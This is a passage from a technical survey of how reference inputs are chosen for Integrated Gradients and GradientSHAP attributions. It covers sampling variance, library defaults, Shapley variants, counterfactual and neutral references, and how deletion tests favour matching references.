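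The term $\mathrm{Var}_r(\mathrm{IG}_i(x; r))$ measures how much the attributions differ between references. The rest measures how much the gradient changes along each line, and in the running example it is zero.

Some researchers instead draw a few references and calculate the whole integral for each. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, study recordings of brain activity, where an all-zero reference makes little sense because a resting brain is rarely silent. They use 32 random references with 32 steps each, which takes 1,024 gradients per input. Drawing a new reference for each of the 1,024 gradients would divide the variance between references by 1,024 instead of 32. This is more accurate unless the variance along the lines from reference to input is more than 31 times the variance between references.

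More draws do not make up for a small background. With ten references, the estimate converges to the average over those ten, which may be far from the average over the population they were drawn from. Erion and colleagues tested how many references they needed on a synthetic dataset of 1,000 examples. They calculated attributions for every example using all 1,000 as references, then compared these with attributions from smaller samples. The mean absolute difference levelled off at 100 to 200 references, so they used 200 in their benchmarks. The number needed depends on how much attributions vary between references, which may be very different for photographs and a deep network. Repeating the calculation with a separately drawn background is a simple way to check whether the background is large enough.

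### GradientSHAP in two software libraries

Most people encounter Expected Gradients through software, often under the name GradientSHAP. In the Python library SHAP, the tool is called GradientExplainer and is documented as an implementation of Expected Gradients. The user supplies a background dataset, and the tool makes 200 draws by default. It also has options for smoothing, which is off by default, and for returning the variances along with the attributions.

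Captum, a library for PyTorch models, offers a version called GradientShap. According to its documentation, it adds random noise to copies of the input, pairs each copy with a random reference, and takes the gradient at a random point between them. It then multiplies the gradient by the difference between input and reference and averages the results. The noise level is zero by default, so a call with the default noise level uses the plain estimator in the pseudocode above. But Captum makes only 5 draws by default, compared with SHAP's 200, so its standard error is more than six times as large for the same model and background.

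Adding noise $\varepsilon$ to the input $x$ also changes what the attributions explain. On average, they sum to the mean score of the noisy copies minus the mean score over the background. For example, the unit $\max(0, x - 10)$ outputs 0 at $x = 10$, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises its mean output to about 0.4, because upward deviations increase the output while downward ones leave it at 0. Captum's built-in error check uses the scores of the noisy copies, so it does not measure this shift.

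The examples in Captum's documentation are a poor guide to choosing a background. Its PyPI page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, shows a call with ten random references whose values have a standard deviation of 0.001, while the noise added to the input has a standard deviation of 0.09. The references are all practically zero, so this is Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference and a noisy input. The example in Captum's source code uses 20 images of random noise. Both calls run correctly, but neither compares the input with real data, so a user who copies them loses the main benefit of the method.

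### Which Shapley value GradientSHAP approximates

The name refers to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among several players. Applied to a model, the rule adds the features one at a time in random order and gives each feature the average change in score when it is added. This requires a value for every partial set of features, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) distinguishes three ways to define it.

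| Version | Value of a set $S$ of features |
|---|---|
| Conditional Expectations Shapley | The mean score over data that have the same values as the input for the features in $S$ |
| Baseline Shapley | The score when the features in $S$ come from the input and the rest from one reference |
| Random Baseline Shapley | The mean of the Baseline Shapley value over references drawn from a distribution |

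The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defines SHAP values by conditional expectations. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this definition can give a large attribution to a feature the model ignores. In one example, almost all the data are (1, 1) or (1, 2) in equal proportions, while (5, 5) is extremely rare. The model squares the second feature and ignores the first. For the input (5, 5), the score is 25 and the mean score is 2.5, a gap of 22.5. Conditional Expectations Shapley gives each feature 11.25, because either value alone identifies the rare data point. Expected Gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second 22.5, because the gradient for the first is zero everywhere.

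They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model uses three of the ten features, but Conditional Expectations Shapley also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Someone checking a model for discrimination could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature such as sex.

According to Captum's *attribution algorithms* page, GradientSHAP approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the model is linear between the input and the references. The definitions in the table show why the approximation needs both assumptions. If the features are independent, knowing some of them tells you nothing about the others, so conditional expectations give the same values as random references. Shapley values also come from switching the features one at a time, while Expected Gradients moves them all together along a straight line.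 This difference in path doesn't matter if the model is linear.

Linearity is sufficient but not necessary. For the bill, averaging over the two possible orders gives $x_1$ an attribution of $(2-a)(b+1)/2$, the same formula as Integrated Gradients. Random Baseline Shapley and Expected Gradients therefore agree on the bill for every background. They can disagree on other functions, such as $\min(x_1, x_2)$, for which Integrated Gradients and Shapley–Shubik differ.

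Independence is the more serious assumption in practice, since it rarely holds for pixels or medical measurements. Without it, GradientSHAP attributions may be far from the SHAP values as the 2017 paper defined them. This is not necessarily a defect, because if the goal is to find which features the model uses, a feature it ignores should get zero attribution, however strongly that feature correlates with the others.

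### The benchmarks from 2019

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and a random ranking on two synthetic datasets. Each had 60 features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before noise was added, and the target was a linear function of the features. In one dataset the features were independent, and in the other some formed groups of three with a correlation of 0.99. For the correlated data, they trained a model on 900 examples and tested the attributions on another 100.

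They used 18 measures, all variants of the deletion and insertion tests. Each measure either keeps or removes the top-ranked features and ranks them by positive, negative or absolute attribution. It replaces the missing values with the feature's mean, with values resampled from the data, or with values imputed from the other features. Higher is better on all 18. Four of them show the range of results on the correlated data:

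| Measure | Expected Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Remove positive, mean | 3.612 | 3.539 | 0.035 | −0.053 |
| Keep absolute, imputed | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove absolute, imputed | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

On the correlated data, Expected Gradients came first on 17 of the 18 measures and lost only on "keep absolute, imputed", by 0.001. On the independent data, Erion and colleagues report that it was best on all 18, although two of these are ties with Integrated Gradients to three decimal places. For the correlated data they give a p-value of 0.000072, which is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. But the 18 measures use the same model, data and attributions, so they are far from independent tosses, and the p-value overstates the evidence.

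The margins over Integrated Gradients are mostly around 2 per cent, and the test's design makes a large difference unlikely. For an exactly linear model, Expected Gradients gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients from the background's mean. A network trained on a linear target should come close to this, so the test barely covers the cases where averaging over references matters. The tests also replace missing features with typical values from the data, the same kind of values that Expected Gradients uses as references. Sturmfels and colleagues suspected that a reference gains an advantage when it resembles the replacement values.

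Plain gradients do little better than chance on the signed measures because they ignore the feature's value. In a linear model, a feature with a positive weight raises the score when its value is above average and lowers it when below average, but the gradient is the same in both cases.

For photographs, Erion and colleagues offer only visual evidence. They show, using the Inception V4 classifier and 200 samples, that Expected Gradients can highlight black pixels that Integrated Gradients misses when its reference is black. The 2026 comparisons with recovered references include measured scores for GradientSHAP on photographs.

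### Single draws during training

Erion and colleagues developed Expected Gradients mainly for training. They wanted to add a term to the training loss that penalises undesirable attributions, such as large differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. This requires recalculating the attributions at every training step. Integrated Gradients needs tens or hundreds of gradients each time, and an earlier study found that using it could make training up to 30 times slower.

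In the image experiments with Expected Gradients, one draw per input was enough. The references were other images in the same batch, so they required no extra data loading. Over one pass through the training set, the network saw tens of thousands of references. The experiment on predicting how leukaemia cells respond to drugs used 10 draws, and the one on predicting patient survival, which had a training set of only 100 patients, used 100.

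A single draw does not give an accurate attribution, though. In the running example it gives either (2, 0) or (0, 2), while the correct result is (1, 1). A penalty on the difference between the two attributions would be 2 on every draw, even though the expected attributions are equal. Averaging over many training steps does not fix this, because the mean of the penalties is not the penalty on the mean attributions. Experiments therefore have to show whether single draws work as a training signal.

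The experiments suggest that a smoothness penalty on Expected Gradients attributions can make a model more robust to noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the penalty more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but reduced accuracy on clean images from 93 to 85 per cent. When Erion and colleagues limited the loss on clean images to about one percentage point, the gain in robustness was modest. The experiments compare this penalty with no penalty or with one on plain gradients. They show that Expected Gradients is useful in training, but they don't test whether a background is a better reference than a fixed input.

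### References that contain part of the input

One can also build a background from the observed input itself, rather than from other people's photographs or medical records. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) do this with Shapley Integrated Gradients, which they introduce in *Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value*. They copy randomly chosen patches of the observed image into a default image and use the result as a reference. They repeat this many times and average the Integrated Gradients attributions.

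The partial copies imitate the sets of features in a Shapley calculation, where some features are already present when the next one is added. A patch already in the reference receives zero, and the missing patches share the rest of the score. If the model adds up separate contributions from the patches, each patch receives its full contribution whenever it is missing. All patches are missing equally often, so their average scores are too small but have the right proportions. Liu and colleagues aim only for these proportions and report that the method approximates them in maze simulations.

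How many patches to copy is decided by what they call proportional sampling. In the Shapley formula with $N$ features, a single set of $k$ features has the weight

$$w(k) = \frac{k!\,(N-k-1)!}{N!} = \frac{1}{N\binom{N-1}{k}}.$$

There are $\binom{N-1}{k}$ sets of size $k$ without the feature in question, so together they have a weight of $1/N$, whatever $k$ is. A faithful sampler would therefore choose each size from 0 to $N - 1$ equally often, then pick a random set of that size. The published pseudocode instead chooses the size in proportion to $w(k)$, the weight of one set, which strongly favours the smallest and largest sets. With ten patches, about 86 per cent of the references would be either the plain default image or the observed image with one patch missing, compared with 20 per cent if all sizes were equally likely. Liu and colleagues describe their sampling as an unbiased way to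 estimate Shapley values, but with three or more patches the pseudocode does not choose the sizes equally often.

The default image is also still a fixed reference that someone has to choose. If that image is black, a black patch looks the same whether it is present or missing, so it still receives zero attribution.

### Why this score rather than the average one

With a background, the attributions explain why the model gave this score rather than its average score over the background. They can be hard to interpret because few inputs may score near that average. Suppose a classifier gives half of the background a probability near 0 and the other half a probability near 1. The mean is then about 0.5, and the attributions for an ambiguous photograph with a score of 0.5 add up to about zero. Someone who wants to know why the photograph did not score higher needs references with high scores.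 For this reason, later methods weight or filter the background by the model's output.

Sometimes the right reference is a specific input that already exists. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, discuss banks that forecast their credit losses for regulators and financial reports. Between one forecast and the next, the loans, the economic scenario and the bank's assumptions may all change, and risk managers have to explain how much each change contributed. The inputs to the earlier forecast are the natural reference.

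With a broad background, GradientSHAP's attributions add up to the new forecast minus the average forecast over the background, not to the change between the two runs. In general, they match that change only if the background consists entirely of the earlier run. In that case, GradientSHAP just estimates Integrated Gradients using random positions on the line between the two runs.

The bill shows how misleading the wrong comparison can be. Suppose last month's order was one item at a price of 1, and this month's is two items at the same price. The bill rose from 1 to 2, and Integrated Gradients with last month's order as the reference attributes the whole increase to the number of items. Expected Gradients over the background of (0, 1) and (2, 0) attributes 1 to the number of items and 1 to the price, even though the price did not change. These attributions add up to 2, which is twice the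 actual increase.

Mei and Lin say a broader background can be useful when there are several plausible earlier runs or when the earlier inputs are uncertain. They advise banks to give the background a clear economic meaning and to record it, along with the random seeds and standard errors. Their paper compares the methods by their formulas and reports no experiments.

They also point out that the right reference is not enough if the model has no useful gradient. Credit models often sort balances and other quantities into brackets, so the forecast jumps at the boundaries and is flat in between. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the attributions can be zero even though the forecast has changed. For such inputs, Mei and Lin recommend switching whole groups of inputs from the old run to the new one and averaging each group's effect over all orders. With five groups, this takes 30 additional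 forecasts.

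## From 2020: references chosen by what the model predicts for them

People who pick a black image or a sample of training data as the reference usually don't check what the model predicts for it. From 2020, researchers began using the model being explained to choose the reference. Some look for inputs with a neutral prediction, and others for inputs that the model assigns to a different class. One method tries several references and gives the most weight to those whose attributions do best in a test.

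### Which prediction counts as neutral

In *A baseline for Shapley values in MLPs* (2020), Izzo, Lipani and colleagues fixed a neutral output value and worked backward to an input that produces it. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), Morasso, Dolci and colleagues object that this works only for a single-layer network, because it relies on inverting that layer.

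Such a network computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its output is 0.5 whenever $w \cdot x + b = 0$. This is one equation in $d$ features, so infinitely many inputs are neutral when $d \geq 2$. As with the bill, references with the same score can lead to very different divisions of the same total.

Researchers also disagree about which prediction is neutral. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) use a prediction that gives every class equal probability, an idea they credit to Tan and colleagues. This prediction has the highest possible entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) instead uses the best prediction possible without seeing the case. For a number such as a house price, this is the average outcome, and for a classifier it is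 each class's share of the population.

The two definitions agree when all classes are equally common, but in medicine they can differ greatly. Suppose 1 in 100 people screened has a disease, and the model gives one patient a 20 per cent chance of having it. This is low compared with an even chance, and the attributions add up to −1.4 on the logit scale. It is high compared with the 1 per cent rate among people screened, and the attributions then add up to 3.2. The first set of attributions explains why the model does not classify the patient as ill, and the second explains why the patient's estimated risk is above average.

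### Averaging over real cases with a neutral prediction

Hentschel's working paper deals with the many neutral inputs by averaging over the realistic ones. If $f_0$ is the neutral prediction and $r$ is drawn from the data, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$A_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; r) \,\big|\, f(r) = f_0\big].$$

Few data points will have a prediction of exactly $f_0$, so the method gives more weight to points whose predictions are closer to it. It then adjusts the weights as little as possible to make the weighted mean prediction exactly $f_0$. With more data, the weights can concentrate on a narrower range of predictions.

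Suppose the past orders are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), with bills of 0, 1 and 2. The average bill is 1, and only the order (1, 1) has that bill. If the range of predictions is narrow, nearly all the weight goes to this order.

| Reference for the order (2, 1) | Mean score of the references | Score gap | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral past order, (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
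| All three past orders (Expected Gradients) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mean of the past orders, (1, 0.67) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Hentschel treats the other two choices as biased estimates of his own. Expected Gradients gives the right total here but divides it differently among the inputs, while the mean order gives the wrong total as well. These differences count as bias only for someone who, like Hentschel, wants to know why the model predicts this value rather than a neutral one.

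He also points out that references with similar predictions tend to give similar attributions, so the average converges with fewer of them. He reports that this happened in his examples, which cover a synthetic regression, handwritten digits and house prices.

The method does not need to model the distribution of the inputs because it conditions only on the prediction, which Hentschel describes as low-dimensional. That is true of a house price, but for a classifier the probabilities of all the classes have to match. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, hardly any photograph will get a probability near 1/1,000 for each one. The method would then have to include photographs with confident predictions, which are neutral only when averaged together.

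### Steering the input toward an undecided prediction

FRInGe builds its reference from the observed image, so it does not need to find a neutral input in the data. It changes the image step by step until the model's predicted probabilities are as close as possible to equal for all classes. The final image is the reference, and the images along the way form the path.

The method first computes a route between predictions. Class probabilities add up to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The shortest route between two predictions on that sphere is an arc. For example, with two classes, the point halfway along the arc from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to an even split is about 0.72 and 0.28. The method divides the arc into short stages, then changes the image to follow them.

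At each stage, let $g$ be the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next one on the route. The direction of change $v$ solves

$$(G + \lambda I)\,v = g.$$

The matrix $G$ describes how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the image, and $\lambda$ penalises large changes to the pixels. Moving the image along $-v$ brings the prediction closer to its target. Each step is kept small by limits on the change in prediction and the change in pixels, and extra smoothness terms discourage speckled changes. Martino and Tschiatschek then sum the gradients of the explained class's logit along the path.

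Because of these limits, the path can stop before the prediction is uniform. Completeness still holds for the image the path reaches, so they check separately whether that image is neutral. Their faster variant, FRInGe-B, merges all classes except the one being explained, which avoids the slow part of solving for $v$.

Across six ImageNet classifiers, FRInGe's clearest improvement was on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which tests whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in score as pixels are altered. Martino and Tschiatschek call it only competitive on the more common perturbation tests. Because FRInGe changes both the path and the reference, these results do not show how much of the improvement comes from using a neutral reference.

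### The nearest point on the decision boundary

With two classes, the decision boundary consists of the inputs for which the model predicts a probability of 0.5 for each class. Morasso and colleagues propose choosing a reference on this boundary, within the range of the training data, and as close as possible to the observed input.

Their search starts at an input and picks a random training example from the class the model currently considers less likely. It moves the input toward that example, taking larger steps when the prediction is further from 0.5. If a step crosses the decision boundary, the next one moves toward an example of the other class. The search stops when the prediction is close enough to 0.5. Repeating the search gives multiple boundary points, and the user takes the one nearest to the observed input.

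Every line between two examples that the model puts in different classes contains a boundary point, because the model's output changes continuously along the line. The paper's argument that the search always finds such a point is weaker. It shows that the step size is zero only on the boundary, but an optional setting also shrinks the steps over time, and they can become too small to reach the boundary. Moving toward real examples also doesn't guarantee a realistic reference, since a point between two photographs looks like a double exposure.

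Morasso and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic datasets. Two had two features, one had three, and one consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features, of which 53 were informative. On the two-feature datasets, the boundary points matched those from SplineCAM, which computes the boundary exactly. In the examples they show, the nearest boundary point gave only positive attributions, while more distant references gave both positive and negative ones. They count the positive signs as a success but report no score for how well the attributions identify the 53 informative features.

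Positive attributions are what the geometry leads one to expect. The line from the nearest boundary point to the input starts out along the gradient, so each feature initially moves in the direction that raises the score. For a linear model with logit $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the nearest boundary point and the resulting attributions are

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

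When the reference for a linear model is the nearest point on the decision boundary, each feature's share of the attribution depends only on the weights and is the same for every input. For example, if $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (3, −1), an all-zero reference, which is also on the boundary, gives attributions of 3 and −1. The nearest boundary point, (2, −2), gives both features 1, so the explanation no longer shows that $x_2$ counts against the predicted class.

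The nearest point also depends on the units. Suppose a model classifies an order as large if the bill is above 1. For an order of two items at a price of 1, or (2, 1), the nearest boundary point is about (1.87, 0.54). Using it as the reference attributes 0.10 to the number of items and 0.90 to the price. If the price is in cents, lowering it by half a unit of currency counts as a move of 50. The nearest boundary point is then almost exactly one item at the full price, and the number of items receives nearly all of the attribution. Users have to decide how to scale the features before applying this rule.

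### References from another class

People often want to know why the model chose one class instead of a particular alternative. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, answer this by altering the observed input until it resembles an example of the alternative class. For a photograph of a Doberman, they take a photograph from a different class as the example and record its activations in the network's second-to-last layer. If $h$ denotes these activations, $x^r$ the example and $\delta$ the total change so far, each step computes

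$$g = \nabla_x \lVert h(x + \delta) - h(x^r) \rVert_2, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the step size. After a fixed number of steps, $x + \delta$ becomes the reference, and the intermediate images become the path. The attributions therefore multiply two gradients at each step: the gradient of the explained class's score and the gradient of the distance from the example. A pixel gets a large attribution only if it affects both.

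A reference made by changing the original photograph keeps most of the scene the same, whereas an unrelated photograph would differ almost everywhere. But the published algorithm doesn't check that the final image has changed class. It also uses the network's internal activations, which can differ between two networks with identical outputs. The search may then produce different references for the two networks, so implementation invariance is no longer guaranteed.

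Zhuo and Ge report that their method gives better attributions than earlier methods on photographs, faces, digits, questions in text and maps of faulty semiconductor wafers. It did much worse in an independent test on medical images, described below.

A simpler option is to use unaltered real inputs from the other class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) does this for pathology slides, which are so large that software divides them into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The method compares a tumour slide with patches drawn from 30 tumour-free slides. It avoids three other references because an all-zero list may happen to be meaningful to the classifier, the average patch resembles the most common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide.

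Their method also replaces the class score with the squared distance between the logits of the input and those of the reference:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i = \lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $z$ is the list of logits for all classes. Squaring removes the direction of the change, so the total does not show which logits rose and which fell.

To test the attributions, Vu and colleagues start with patches from the opposite class, add the slide's own patches in order of attribution, and record how soon the model predicts the correct class. With the CLAM classifier on breast cancer slides, Contrastive Integrated Gradients scored 0.950 out of 1 and ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.891. With a simpler classifier, the scores were 0.965 and 0.962.

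All the integrated methods used the same opposite-class patches, so these results don't test the choice of reference. The plain gradient, which uses no reference, scored 0.893 with CLAM, about the same as Integrated Gradients. The advantage on these slides must therefore come at least partly from the squared distance.

### A healthy version of the patient's own image

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) most directly compare a counterfactual reference with the usual ones in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They focus on diseases that show up as something missing. Esophageal manometry, for example, measures pressure in the gullet during swallowing, and some disorders appear as absent pressure. An all-zero reference matches the low values in that region, which therefore receives little or no attribution.

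They ask for a reference that has a neutral score, looks like a plausible medical image, and stays close to the patient's actual image. If the reference differs from that image only where there is disease, only those pixels can receive attribution. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for healthy tissue and removes it from the explanation, just as it hides black pixels when the reference is black.

Geiger and colleagues generate this reference in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Starting from the code of the patient's image, gradient descent changes the code until the classifier being explained labels the reconstruction normal. The second uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in stages. The researchers add noise to the patient's image,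 and the model removes it while being steered toward the class "healthy". This process does not use the classifier being explained.

The VAE search runs for up to 50 steps and stops early only when the classifier gives the normal class a probability of 0.99, so it does not produce the neutral score their definition requires. The resulting attributions explain why the image looks diseased instead of clearly healthy, while attributions from a neutral reference would explain why it looks diseased instead of ambiguous.

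The evaluation covered 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays showing air around a collapsed lung, and 277 brain scans with tumours. Each image had a mask marking the diseased region. The table gives the share of total attribution that falls outside the mask (lower is better) and the precision-recall score, which measures how well the attributions rank pixels inside the mask above the rest (higher is better).

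| Reference | Outside the mask: manometry | Chest | Brain | Precision-recall: manometry | Chest | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Expected Gradients, 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
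| Healthy version, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The healthy versions did best overall, although most of the attribution still fell outside the mask. Their advantage was clearest for manometry and smallest for chest X-rays, where an all-white reference matched the best precision-recall score of 0.15. The generators also did worst on chest X-rays. The VAE's "healthy" chest images were almost as far from real healthy images (388) as the diseased images were (414), measured by the classifier's internal features. For the brain scans, the distances were 291 and 1,240.

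Real images of other, healthy people were much less useful. Averaging over 50 of them left 0.82, 0.92 and 0.74 of the attribution outside the masks, almost the same as for 50 training images of all kinds. The improvement therefore seems to come from matching the patient's own anatomy. The same study tested IG², which alters the patient's own image using only the classifier's gradients. It left 0.88, 0.96 and 0.91 outside, worse than an all-zero reference on all three datasets, so altering the patient's image was not enough by itself. Unlike IG², the VAE and the diffusion model have learned what these medical images look like.

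A mask marks the disease, but the classifier may be using something else. A generator that edits only the diseased region will push the attributions into the mask whatever the classifier relies on, and both generators did change pixels inside the masks more than pixels outside. This does not account for the whole result, because the difference between the image and its healthy version, used directly as the explanation, put 0.87 to 0.97 of the total outside the masks, much more than the attributions did. The classifier's gradients clearly added information about where the disease was.

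Geiger and colleagues also ran deletion tests but decided not to rely on them. As a check, they took the attributions from the all-zero reference and kept only those inside the mask. The resulting map did not consistently do well, and they could not tell whether this was because the classifier used information outside the mask or because the replacement pixels distorted the images.

In another experiment, they inserted tumour-shaped objects into healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect the objects, so the unaltered scan was a perfect reference. The attributions gradually became less accurate as they moved the reference from this scan toward their generated versions and then toward all zeros. This supports their argument that a reference closer to the true healthy image improves the attributions.

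Creating a healthy version took at most about 2.5 seconds per image. Training took 28 to 65 minutes for the VAEs and 11 to 41 hours for the diffusion models.

### Weighting references by a test

A user with several plausible references can also use a test to set each one's weight. Expected Gradients weights every sampled reference equally. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weighted Integrated Gradients, which gives more weight to references whose attributions quickly identify influential pixels.

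For each reference $r_k$, the method calculates attributions and masks the highest-ranked pixels until the model's score falls to half its original value. The number of pixels this takes is $D_k$, and a smaller number means a better reference. The final attribution is

$$\mathrm{WG}_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^n w_k\,\mathrm{IG}_i(x; r_k), \qquad w_k = \frac{1/D_k}{\sum_{j=1}^n 1/D_j}.$$

If three references need 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pixels, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A binary search finds $D_k$ without testing every possible number of pixels. The printed pseudocode seems to have its two branches swapped, since it masks more pixels after the score has fallen too far.

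Tran and colleagues tested seven image classifiers with six references per photograph: black, white, the median colour, the average colour of the corners, and two images of random noise. Weighting lowered the average deletion score across the classifiers from 0.0575 to 0.0428, and raised the average overlap between the highest-ranked pixels and the outline of the object from 0.407 to 0.455. Both measures improved for every classifier.

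The deletion result follows partly from the method's design, because the method chooses its weights with a small deletion test. The overlap result is more independent, though an object's outline shows where the object is, not which pixels the model used. The comparison method, which the paper calls Expected Gradients, averaged the same six artificial images instead of sampling real ones. The results therefore support weighting a mixed set of simple references, but don't show that this beats a background of real photographs.

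Weighting took 3.45 seconds per image, compared with 0.60 for equal averaging. It also makes attributions harder to compare between images, because they add up to the score minus the weighted mean score of the references, and the weights are different for every image.

### Whether the model's errors enter the explanation

A common objection to all these methods is that a flawed model will lead to a flawed reference. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier has learned to recognise the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, instead of the collapse. A search guided by this classifier could produce a "normal" image by removing the tube and leaving the lung collapsed, so the reference would not show a healthy patient.

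The attributions, however, would highlight the tube, and a developer needs to know that the classifier depends on it. A generator that doesn't use the classifier might instead make the lung look healthy and leave the tube in place. The tube would then be identical in the image and the reference, so its attribution would be zero and the classifier's error would be hidden.

The objection is stronger when the search relies on changes that mean nothing to people, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of the tampered microscope photograph. IG² and FRInGe both alter pixels by following the model's gradients, so they can have this problem, although FRInGe's smoothness terms are meant to limit it. Searching through a VAE's codes restricts the changes to images the VAE can produce. Hentschel's method avoids the problem by using only real inputs.

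In the medical study, the VAE search used guidance from the explained classifier and the diffusion model did not, yet both did better than the all-zero reference on all three datasets. The VAE did better than the diffusion model on manometry and worse on chest X-rays. The two generators also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of guidance, but it does show that the improvement over the all-zero reference does not depend on guidance.

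One argument for these methods is that explaining why the model chose one class rather than another requires a reference that the model assigns to the other class. If the reference is a healthy image that the model misclassifies as diseased, its score may be close to the input's, and the attributions cannot explain why the model chose "diseased" over "healthy" for the input.

This justifies checking the model's prediction for a proposed reference, but the search for a reference doesn't have to use the model's gradients. One could generate a healthy version independently of the model, then reject it if the model does not classify it as healthy.

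With more than two classes, the score needs attention as well. A reference can lower the score for class A because it looks like class C, which says little about why A beat B. The quantity to explain is the difference between the logits of A and B. Because Integrated Gradients is linear, one can calculate attributions for each logit with the same reference and subtract them. The results add up to

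$$\big[f_A(x) - f_B(x)\big] - \big[f_A(x') - f_B(x')\big],$$

which is how much further A is ahead of B on the observed input than on the reference.

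## From 2020: testing one reference against another

Researchers who propose a new reference often support it with a deletion score. But a model needs a value for every feature, so testers have to replace each feature they delete. The replacement values form another input, and the test measures how the model's output changes as the observed input turns into it. That other input is the test's own reference, so the test favors attributions that use the same one. There were already signs of this in the 2020 ablation tests on photographs.

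### The replacement values are a reference

In the running example, the bill is $x_1x_2$ and the observed input is (2, 1). Suppose the tester takes the replacement values from (0, 1). Replacing the number of items with 0 lowers the bill by 2, while replacing the price with 1 changes nothing. These effects, 2 and 0, equal the Integrated Gradients attributions from the reference (0, 1). If the replacement values come from (2, 0), the effects are 0 and 2, which equal the attributions from that reference.

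The table shows the resulting deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Reference for the attributions | Attributions | Replace with (0, 1) | Replace with (2, 0) | Replace with (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each reference wins the test that shares its values, and replacing with zeros produces a tie.

For some models, this advantage is a mathematical certainty. Suppose the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, and the tester takes the replacement values from $r$. After the tester replaces a set $S$ of features, the score is

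$$f(x) - \sum_{i \in S}\big[f_i(x_i) - f_i(r_i)\big].$$

The term in brackets is also the Integrated Gradients attribution for feature $i$ when $r$ is the reference. Replacing the features with the largest attributions first gives the lowest possible score at every step, so no other reference can do better than $r$ on this test. The same reasoning applies to an insertion test that starts from $r$.

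When a model combines features, the match is no longer exact. Replacing either feature with zero lowers the bill by 2, but Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) attributes only 1 to each. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey still call strong dependence on the replacement the main limitation of deletion and insertion scores.

Retraining the model on altered inputs keeps the score from dropping just because they are unfamiliar. But retraining takes a lot of compute, and it produces a different model from the one the attributions explain.

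### Searching for the reference that scores best

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025) accept that different tests favour different references. Their method, Baseline Exploration-Exploitation (BEE), searches for the reference that does best on a chosen test. It usually works on a network's last convolutional or attention layer, so its references are lists of internal values, such as a convolutional layer's activations, instead of images.

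There are five types of reference: a constant, a blurred copy of the observed activations, uniform noise, random noise centred on the observed activations, and activations from training images. BEE first learns from 5,000 images which type to draw:

1. A second network converts the image into a list of numbers, $c(x)$, that describes it.
2. For each type $b$, BEE keeps a probability distribution over a list of weights $w_b$. It draws one list for each type and picks the type with the largest $c(x) \cdot w_b$. A type with uncertain weights sometimes gets a high value by chance, so BEE continues to try types it knows little about.
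3. It draws a reference of the chosen type, calculates an attribution map, and scores the map on the chosen test.
4. It compares the score with earlier ones. A map that ranks above 80 per cent of them earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and −1 otherwise. BEE then updates the weights for that type and the second network.

For a new image, BEE draws eight references, calculates a map from each, runs the test on all eight maps and keeps the best. An optional version continues learning on the new image.

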